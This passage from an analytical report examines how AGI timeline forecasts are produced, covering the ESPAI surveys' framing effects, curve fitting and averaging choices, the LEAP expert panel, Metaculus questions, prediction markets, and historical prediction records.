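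Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. The evidence from 2016 points to the questions about particular jobs as the cause, but it can't separate their effect from that of the word "occupation". AI Impacts could separate the two by asking some people about all occupations without first asking about particular jobs, and asking others about HLMI after the job questions.

### Given years or given probabilities

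The software also split respondents into two groups, one giving years for fixed probabilities and the other giving probabilities for fixed years. The table shows the median 2023 answers about HLMI.

| Version | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 10% chance | 5 years |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 90% chance | 50 years |
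| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

A 50% chance is 20 years away in one version and 40 years away in the other, even though both ask for points on the same cumulative distribution. When the team combined the answers within each version, the wait for a 50% chance was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years. The published date of 2047, a wait of 24 years, mixes the two versions. It would have been about 2040 if everyone had received fixed probabilities, and about 2057 if everyone had received fixed years.

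The effect also appears in questions about things other than HLMI. When asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has established why fixed years produce later forecasts. One possible reason is that asking for the year by which an event has a 90% chance of happening encourages people to assume that it will happen, because they have to give a year unless they take the trouble to write "never". People asked about the next 10, 20 and 40 years can answer 0% each time.

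In 2016, Grace and colleagues found the effect in all their forecasting questions and in their pilot studies. Earlier forecasting research had also documented it but gave no clear guidance on which version of a question produces more accurate answers, so the team averaged the two. Averaging is a reasonable way to avoid choosing without evidence, but the result is accurate only if the errors in the two versions cancel out, and nobody knows whether they do.

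This problem affects comparisons between surveys less, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost unchanged. It even kept a mistake from 2016, in which the fixed-years question about HLMI asks about 40 years instead of the 50 used in the other questions. Even the 34-year wait in 2023 was shorter than the combined wait in 2022. The evidence that researchers' expectations moved earlier is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular date.

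Grace and colleagues accept that these effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts. They mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds for rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and know the subject better, so they may be less easily swayed.

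### From three answers to a curve

Some respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI, while others give the chance of AGI by fixed years such as 2040. The first kind of answer doesn't directly give a probability for 2040, so to combine the two, the team needs a complete probability curve for each respondent.

The ESPAI team used the gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times that start at zero and have no upper limit. Two numbers determine each curve: one sets its shape, and the other stretches it over a longer or shorter period. For each respondent, a computer finds the pair of numbers that minimizes

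Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

where pᵢ is the probability in the respondent's i-th answer, tᵢ is the year in that answer, and F(tᵢ) is the height of the curve in that year. The team then takes the mean of all the curves, year by year. If half the respondents' curves stand at 20% in 2040 and the other half at 60%, the combined curve stands at 40%.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but usually not through a third. Suppose someone expects a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. This person thinks AI will probably succeed soon, but if it doesn't, the obstacle may last for generations. The gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after only 35 years and is above 99.99% by year 100, so it gives almost no probability to the long wait that the person considered possible. The squared error at year 100 is still only about 0.01,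 because the curve is only about 10 percentage points above the person's estimate.

Adamczewski found real cases like this in the 2023 data. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raised the odds 777-fold. He judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the responses he examined. The large errors were always at the 10% or 90% point, never at the 50% point.

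Adamczewski tried a measure of error that penalizes mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and even a bad one changes a person's probability by only about ten percentage points at one end of the curve. Averaging over hundreds of people removes most of that difference. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, but none of the many variations he ran had a dramatic effect.

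His flexible curves are proprietary, and the code gets them from a paid service, but he has published the fitted curves. Their being proprietary would be a more serious drawback if the choice of curve mattered more.

### Two ways to average a pair of forecasts

The rule for combining the curves matters much more. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. Their arithmetic mean is 5.5%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, even though they now think the event is ten times less likely.

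The geometric mean of odds responds much more to such a change. To calculate it, convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). Multiply the two odds, take the square root, and convert the result back into a probability. A 1% chance is odds of 1/99 and a 10% chance is odds of 1/9, so

√(1/99 × 1/9) = 0.0335, and 0.0335 / 1.0335 = 3.2%

A 0.1% chance is odds of 1/999, which gives

√(1/999 × 1/9) = 0.0105, and 0.0105 / 1.0105 = 1.0%

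| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The better rule depends on why the skeptic gave such a low number. The geometric mean lets that one answer dominate, which is a problem if the skeptic is merely overconfident. The arithmetic mean is worse if the skeptic has strong evidence, because it wastes most of that evidence.

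A plain geometric mean doesn't work on ESPAI's data. For almost any year, many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and many people gave exactly those answers. A single 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. An analyst can avoid this by limiting how extreme a forecast can be, but the result then depends heavily on the limit. Adamczewski found that the published curves look roughly like a geometric mean with every forecast below 10% raised to 10% and every forecast above 90% lowered to 90%. He considers this adjustment extreme because half of the respondents were asked specifically about 10% and 90% chances.

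Averaging the years instead of the probabilities gives even worse results. In 2023, the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. In the published method, a person who answers "never" contributes a probability near zero for every year, so the exact number of years recorded hardly matters.

### Mean, median and the confidence band

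Another option is to take the median probability for each year. Suppose five researchers give FAOL chances of 0%, 1%, 2%, 60% and 90% by some year. The mean is 31% and the median is 2%. Both are valid summaries, but the mean reflects how confident the two optimists are, while the median would still be 2% if they had both said 3%.

The real answers about FAOL are similarly uneven. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the curves give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which pulls the mean far above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Most respondents think FAOL is almost certain to have happened by 2500, but a substantial minority don't, so the mean for that year is well below the median.

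This minority explains why the published method doesn't reach an 80% chance of FAOL until the year 2843. If more than a fifth of the respondents have probabilities close to zero, the mean can't reach 80%, however certain everyone else is. The median reaches 80% as soon as half of the respondents do. A median forecast generally starts lower than a mean forecast and later overtakes it, so it looks more confident.

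A graph of the mean usually has a shaded band around it, which readers can easily mistake for the range of expert opinion. Grace and colleagues made their 2016 band by bootstrapping. A computer draws a random sample from the respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the mean curve. It does this 10,000 times. The band contains the middle 95% of the results for each year, and shows how much the mean might have differed if other researchers from the same population had answered.

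The band can be narrow even when experts disagree completely. If 800 researchers give an event a 0% chance and another 800 give it 100%, the mean is 50% and the 95% band runs from about 47.5% to 52.5%, far from anyone's estimate. With four times as many respondents, equally divided, the band would be half as wide. The band for HLMI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more researchers responded, and Grace and colleagues warn that the researchers' predictions had not converged.

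A band covering 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole graph. Among people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% put it at 4% or less and another 15% put it at 75% or more.

### Adamczewski's single forecast

In his December 2024 reanalysis, Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast for the automation of all tasks or occupations. More people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight. He also used the median and his flexible curves. The table compares his result with the results he calculated using the published method.

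| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His table has 2110 for FAOL, where the survey paper has 2116. When he applied his method to the two questions separately, he got 50% years very similar to the published ones. Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes from merging the questions, not from better statistics.

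Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean. He chose it mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether an analyst combines probabilities or years. He has moderate confidence in merging the questions. He is most confident about a change to the graph, which now shows the middle half of the individual curves. For 2048, a quarter of the curves were below 1% and a quarter were above 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%.

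Even that range reflects differences in the questions as well as disagreement among experts. Respondents received different versions, and some would have answered another version quite differently. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of divided.

His main argument for merging is that readers will remember one date whatever the authors do, and if there are two, they can choose the one that suits them. He also points out that the ESPAI team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ greatly too.

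Combining the HLMI and FAOL answers into one date, 2073, is hard to justify. The fixed-year and fixed-probability versions of a question clearly refer to the same event, but some respondents may have understood HLMI and FAOL as different events. In that case, 2073 isn't a forecast of either. If they are the same event, at least one question produced badly distorted answers, and averaging those with better ones doesn't remove the distortion. The date also depends on the choice to weight the two questions equally, which makes each FAOL answer count for more than twice as much as an HLMI answer.

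A merged date also hides the gap between the two questions' results, 2047 and 2116, which is probably their most useful evidence of how firmly researchers hold their views. Adamczewski wants the separate results to remain available and advises against quoting any single year. For a short summary, he prefers to give two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is better than a bare median, but it still omits the separate result for each question.

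### The date that people quote

Adamczewski's worry about selective quotation has some support. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, and Google Scholar's order isn't random. VentureBeat also used the HLMI forecast in a headline, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

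The survey paper gives both dates in its abstract. The HLMI date may be quoted more often because HLMI sounds more like AGI, or because a date within most readers' lifetimes makes a better story. Writers who want to argue that AI is an urgent problem also have a reason to prefer it, and those who want to argue the opposite could quote 2116 alone.

RAND's 2026 report mentions both dates but explains the gap between them incorrectly. Sarma and colleagues write in its summary that FAOL requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". AI Impacts had told respondents the opposite: "Think feasibility, not adoption".

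Their chapter on forecasting methods also wrongly defines HLMI as the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is Müller and Bostrom's older definition and is easier to meet. The report's summary defines HLMI correctly. Language models drafted most of the text, and the RAND team says it had to correct drafts that confused distinct concepts.

Both errors make the 69-year gap look like the time researchers expect between an easier achievement and a harder one. A policymaker who relied on this account might conclude that AI researchers expect society to have seven decades to adjust between the arrival of human-level AI and its widespread use, but ESPAI had no question about how long adoption would take.

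## Repeated expert panels and forecasting platforms

AI Impacts invites a new group of researchers to each of its surveys, so when the median date changes, readers can't tell how many individuals changed their minds or in which direction. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same people, and has sent them a new survey about once a month since June 2025. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus also record when people change their minds, but nobody controls who takes part.

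### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted experts whom a policymaker would be likely to consult. It invited highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, research staff at policy organizations, and people who had written top-rated conference papers or worked on leading AI models (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Invitees could also recommend others. 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

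LEAP is therefore a better guide than ESPAI to what prominent people in several fields think, but a worse guide to what AI researchers think, since fewer than a quarter of its experts are computer scientists.

LEAP's participation rate is also lower. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey, compared with 15% for ESPAI. (Most of the other 59 experts probably joined on someone's recommendation.) The lower rate is understandable because LEAP takes much more of their time, but it leaves more room for non-response bias.

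Some of that bias is visible in the first survey, where 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of the people the institute originally meant to reach. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of the intended group. The institute corrects for this by giving some answers more weight, so that the weighted panel resembles the original list in age, experience, employer and several other respects. Murphy and colleagues found that this hardly changed the results. But weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded, such as a tendency for skeptics to ignore the invitation.

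### What the panelists do

LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000. It also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward people for reporting what they believe. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one and the median superforecaster spent 90, while ESPAI took about 16 minutes. A LEAP survey has only five or six forecasting questions, and each comes with background data and a resolution rule.

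When the answer is a number, panelists usually give three: a median, a value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and one it has a 25% chance of exceeding. This lets the institute separate two kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance of the experts' central estimates

Across all the questions of this type in the first three surveys, the experts' individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance, and disagreement between them made up 51%. If they had all agreed on the central estimate but remained as unsure individually, about half the variance would have remained.

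Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, which can show why they disagree. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), people who expected this soon cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would replace government action.

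The same question shows how a precise resolution rule can exclude an event that seems to fit. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. The order didn't count because the question was about restrictions on release, and the models had already been released.

The main benefit of a panel is that the institute can ask the same people a question again and see how individual answers change, whereas surveys of different people would show only the change in the average. In its first survey and again in its eighth, about nine months later, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from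 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

This benefit depends on people staying in the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers to the second survey from 277 of the 339 experts who took part in at least one of the first three. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth surveys. If people who lose interest in AI also tend to drop out, the remaining panel will seem more impressed by AI over time.

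### The panel's forecast for AGI

The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

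This is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways, since it leaves out physical work, allows for a few tasks that AI can't do and doesn't require the machine to be cheaper than a person. It is harder in other ways, since a company must be selling the system and a single office job that is hard to automate would be enough to delay it.

The panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability of such agreement. The median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

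A footnote to the same post describes the question differently, as when an AI product will first outperform the best humans at "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This version compares AI with the best humans instead of the 90th percentile, replaces 90% of tasks with the vaguer "vast majority", and omits the cost limit and the vote. The post doesn't reconcile the two versions. The fuller definition appears next to the results, so it is the one to quote with them, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on its exact thresholds.

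### From a conditional median to an overall one

The year 2050 is a conditional median, because it applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The overall probability for any year is smaller:

chance by year t = chance before 2100 × chance by year t, if it happens before 2100

Applying the 80% to the published years gives these figures.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
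|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. The correction would be small for someone who was 95% sure that AGI would arrive this century. It would add roughly 20 years or more for someone who gave it a 60% chance. Someone who gave it less than a 50% chance would have no overall median before 2100.

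The 2057 figure is an estimate because it combines the median answers to two questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other. The institute could calculate it properly by working out each panelist's overall curve and then combining the curves.

With this correction, LEAP's date is about ten years later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI, even though LEAP's survey came two and a half years later and left out physical work. LEAP's uncorrected 2050 is closer, but the two dates aren't comparable because ESPAI's isn't conditional on HLMI ever arriving. The words "every occupation" may explain some of the gap, since ESPAI respondents gave much later dates when asked about occupations. The choice of experts, or the requirement that a majority of them agree, may also contribute.

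LEAP also hasn't repeated its question about the AGI date, although a panel is supposed to track how the same people's forecasts change. The ninth survey covered risks, and the institute planned to devote the tenth to AI's benefits. Until LEAP asks again, it can't show whether the people who gave 2050 are moving toward earlier or later dates.

### Asking the panel to judge

No published statistic will show that AGI exists, so the institute asks people to forecast what the panel itself will say. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution. It gives the institute an outcome to score, so it can pay for accuracy even on a vague question.

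LEAP's first survey used this method to ask about the speed of AI progress. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, according to the first version of the paper on LEAP, released in November 2025.

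Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the institute had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard argued that a predicted share of the panel can't be read as a probability. Similarly, a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning the election.

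The blogger titotal, who had earlier criticized the *AI 2027* model, worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Take someone who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect the panel to be fallible. If progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and if it isn't, there is still a 20% chance. The probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

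0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The share of panelists is a third quantity. Suppose the same person expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 15% to choose it otherwise. The average share is

0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 15% = 30%

The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is 30%. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 15%, the more likely of the two outcomes. A forecaster with a single belief about AI can therefore answer 15%, 23%, 30% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring method.

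The calculation can also run backward. If a is the share that would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, b the share that would choose it otherwise, and s the answer, then the chance of rapid progress is

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

Suppose 80% of the panel would say the event had happened if it did, and 15% would say so if it didn't. The published 23% would then correspond to a 12% probability of the event. The probability would be 38% if those shares were 60% and zero, and 23% if the whole panel would judge correctly. Nobody asked the panelists to estimate these shares, so the published figure can't be converted into a probability.

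Bouchard also gave the example of asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that an Icelandic volcano has erupted since the question was asked. The share will be almost exactly 0% or 100%. Under squared-error scoring, someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer 51%, the probability-weighted average of the possible shares, even though it might seem that they have to answer 100%. The institute's method therefore recovers the probability of an event that everyone can recognize. It fails when observers may disagree about what happened, which is also when a vote seems most necessary.

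All this assumes that panelists answered the question as written and did the arithmetic. titotal doubts that many did, because the question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. If most panelists instead gave their own probability of rapid progress, the 23% chance originally reported may have been close to what they believed, but there is no way to tell from the answers.

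The institute accepted the criticism and had changed the wording by early December 2025. In the paper's new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the method on the grounds that it rewards accuracy and that even a panelist who would always vote "rapid" can usefully predict how the others will vote. He also thought the error made little difference to the paper's main findings, which rest on many questions. That is fair, since this was one question out of 18, but few of the others asked about AI progress as a whole, and the institute had featured the 23% in its own announcement.

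titotal suggested asking people directly for the probability of each scenario, and separately for a prediction of the panel's vote. Researchers could then score the second answer and still learn the first. This would lengthen the survey slightly and seems well worth it.

Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI does about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their view, and the label "slow" may have led others to treat a great deal of progress as the minimum. Bouchard called the slow scenario AGI or nearly AGI, and put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000. That estimate now looks far too low for software, since AI can often complete much larger projects. The concern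 about the label remains, because the institute can't tell how much these scenarios influenced the answers without trying another set.

The AGI question in the eighth survey asks for the chance that a majority will agree that AGI exists, which avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. But panelists are still forecasting a vote, so if they expect their colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI exists, they will give later dates than they would for AGI itself. They also have to imagine who will be on the panel in 2050 or 2090, when few of its present members will still be working.

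### Two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus instead tries to define AGI by tests that a machine either passes or fails. Its two best-known AGI questions both opened in 2020. The table lists the main criteria for each question, and a single unified system must meet all of them.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
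| Knowledge and reasoning | Solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics | Average 90% on a broad multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Practical skill | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |

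These tests leave less to opinion than a vote does, but the rules still allow for some. The weaker question, as reproduced by Our World in Data (2023), can resolve through a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority, so the panel of judges is even smaller than LEAP's. The developers' statement is also a weak point, because an AI company could benefit from announcing that it had met the criteria.

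About 1,900 people had forecast on the stronger question by December 2026, each entering a probability curve over future dates. Metaculus combines these curves into a community forecast, giving more weight to recent entries, so someone who forecast in 2021 and never came back has little influence. This keeps the forecast up to date, but it also lets the most active users, or a wave of newcomers after a big announcement, move it.

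Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. Other groups using the same definition gave very different dates. In 2022, the median forecast among 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team whose members have excellent records and have followed AI closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains some of the difference, so the choice of forecasters can't explain all of it.

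Metaculus forecasts are also not independent of the estimates by small teams. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was one of Samotsvety's leaders. In early December 2026, the factors listed beside the Metaculus question on general AI included one of the AI Futures Project's timelines updates. Users may sensibly adjust their forecasts in response to that work, but a reader who then treats the Metaculus and AI Futures Project dates as separate evidence counts some of the same reasoning twice.

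### How the Metaculus dates have moved

The table shows the community forecast for the stronger question on several dates. The March 2026 figure comes from a copy of the page saved by the Longterm Wiki.

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | Not available |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | Not available |
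| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | Not available |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | Not available |

The median date moved earlier by about 40 years between 2020 and early 2025. It then moved later by more than three years during 2025 and returned to April 2030 during 2026. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians followed the same pattern in those two years, which suggests the forecasters were all responding to the same news, or to one another.

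The first and last medians since the beginning of 2025 are both April 2030, but the forecasts behind them differ. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by October 2026, which it did not. Removing that 25% and leaving the rest of the curve unchanged would have moved the median to about 2034. The December 2026 median is about four years earlier than that, so forecasters must have come to expect considerably faster progress.

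The weaker question has an earlier date, as it should. At some point before March 2025, its median was October 18, 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. That day passed without the question resolving. The median on Anthony's question was April 2027 in September 2025 and October 2027 by the end of October. The passage of time alone can't explain a six-month shift in less than two months. The stronger question's forecast was also later than usual that autumn.

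The Metaculus median of 2030 and LEAP's overall median of about 2057 are about 27 years apart, although both date from 2026. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. A system could pass four tests and still be worse than a good professional at many office jobs, and a panel majority might take years to agree that it was better. The forecasters also differ, and those on Metaculus had seven more months of news. Asking the same people both questions would show how much of the gap comes from the wording, but nobody has done this.

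### Prices on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 29 cents, its price implies a 29% chance of the event. Traders who think the chance is higher can buy, which raises the price. Traders on Manifold use play money.

In April 2026, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on general AI gave an expected year of 2036. That figure was a mean, while the Metaculus figure from the previous month, September 2032, was a median. The mean of such a forecast is usually later than the median, because a small chance of a very late date pulls it up. If the years 2028, 2032, 2034 and 2060 are equally likely, for example, the median is 2033 but the mean is between 2038 and 2039. The two forecasts may therefore have disagreed very little. The Manifold market also had only about two dozen traders, so one confident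 person could have moved it.

### Passing the tests without having AGI

Some forecasters seem to share 80,000 Hours' concern that a system could meet the Metaculus criteria without being AGI. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. The price implied a 76% chance that it would, but only seven people had traded, and the outcome depends on the creator's own sense of the term.

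A very capable system can also fail to meet a question's criteria. The weaker question limits how many SAT exams a system may have seen in training, to make sure that it can reason and hasn't memorized answers. Today's models are trained on so much text that they have probably seen far more, so a system could be much better at mathematics than any student and still break the rule. *Montezuma's Revenge* is another such obstacle. A Manifold trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the game and the requirement for a single unified system. Such a bet can be right whether or not AI is very capable.

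Forecasters who study the resolution criteria carefully will predict when those criteria will be met, while many readers take the result as a prediction of AGI. Scoring requires precise criteria, but these were written in 2020, before anyone knew which abilities AI would acquire first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains about resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus in general.

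### Weak rewards for distant forecasts

Prediction markets work best when traders can profit soon from correcting a wrong price. Suppose that at the end of 2026, a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 costs 50 cents. In a savings account at 4% interest, 50 cents would grow to 71 cents over those nine years, so the contract is a better investment only for someone who thinks the chance of AGI is above 71%. The opposite contract, which pays if AGI doesn't arrive, also costs 50 cents and is worth buying only for someone who puts the chance below 29%. Anyone with an estimate between 29% and 71% would expect to earn more from the savings account, so the price could stay at 50 cents even if nearly all of these people thought the chance was 65%.

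An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up, but it can do little about the possibility that AGI will change what money is worth. Someone who expects AGI to bring disaster or great abundance has little reason to buy a contract that pays only if AGI arrives.

Metaculus users don't tie up money, but their rewards are also distant. The general AI question can stay open until December 2199. The site also compares forecasters by their predictions at one fixed moment, called the spot scoring time. For this question, that was August 25, 2020, two days after it opened, so later improvements can't affect that score. People who update their forecasts today do so mostly out of interest or because others are watching.

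Good results on ordinary questions don't remove this difficulty. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Because the study covered only resolved questions, with forecasts made hours to years ahead, it couldn't test a question that may stay open for decades.

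AI systems can now also make many of the shorter-range forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional Metaculus forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance. A year earlier, they had led by about 20 points. Bots don't get bored or need prizes, so they could keep a long-range forecast up to date at little cost. But their developers have improved them on questions with known answers, and Alexander notes that researchers don't yet know how far that success carries over to other kinds of question.

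## How past forecasts have turned out

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950, and some of those dates have passed. Many forecasts of smaller steps, such as a contest win or a benchmark score, can also be checked now. Nobody can score the Metaculus question on general AI until it resolves, which could take until 2199.

### Six decades of predicted dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied AI predictions made from 1950 onward. Two researchers had collected 257 predictions from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

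Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the predictor gave one. When someone had predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligence, he used the date unchanged. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgment call, since they can mean a range starting now or a date about thirty years away.

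These choices affect the results. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same data, gives the example of two people, one who says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another who says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule could put their predictions 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered this cluster weak evidence of a bias. Some of it may come from the midpoint rule, which can record "within 40 years" as 20 years.

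They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the number of years until the predicted arrival of AI.

By 2012, 15 of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied had failed. The time between making a prediction and the date it gave was distributed much the same in this group as in the rest of the data, which they took as a sign that newer predictions might share the same errors. The comparison is flawed because the failed group leaves out predictions too long-range to have failed yet. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within 42 years.

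The oldest predictions are the best evidence of a shared error. AI Impacts counted six made before 1980. All of them put AI less than 30 years away, the median wait in the data, and those dates have all passed without AGI. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would be 1.6%.

### The mistaken comparison of experts and non-experts

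Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. Their data recorded how each predictor had reached the date, with "expert authority" as one of eight options, but not whether the predictor was an expert. They had apparently read "expert authority" as "expert". As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

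Armstrong then sorted the predictors again, by what they did for a living.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

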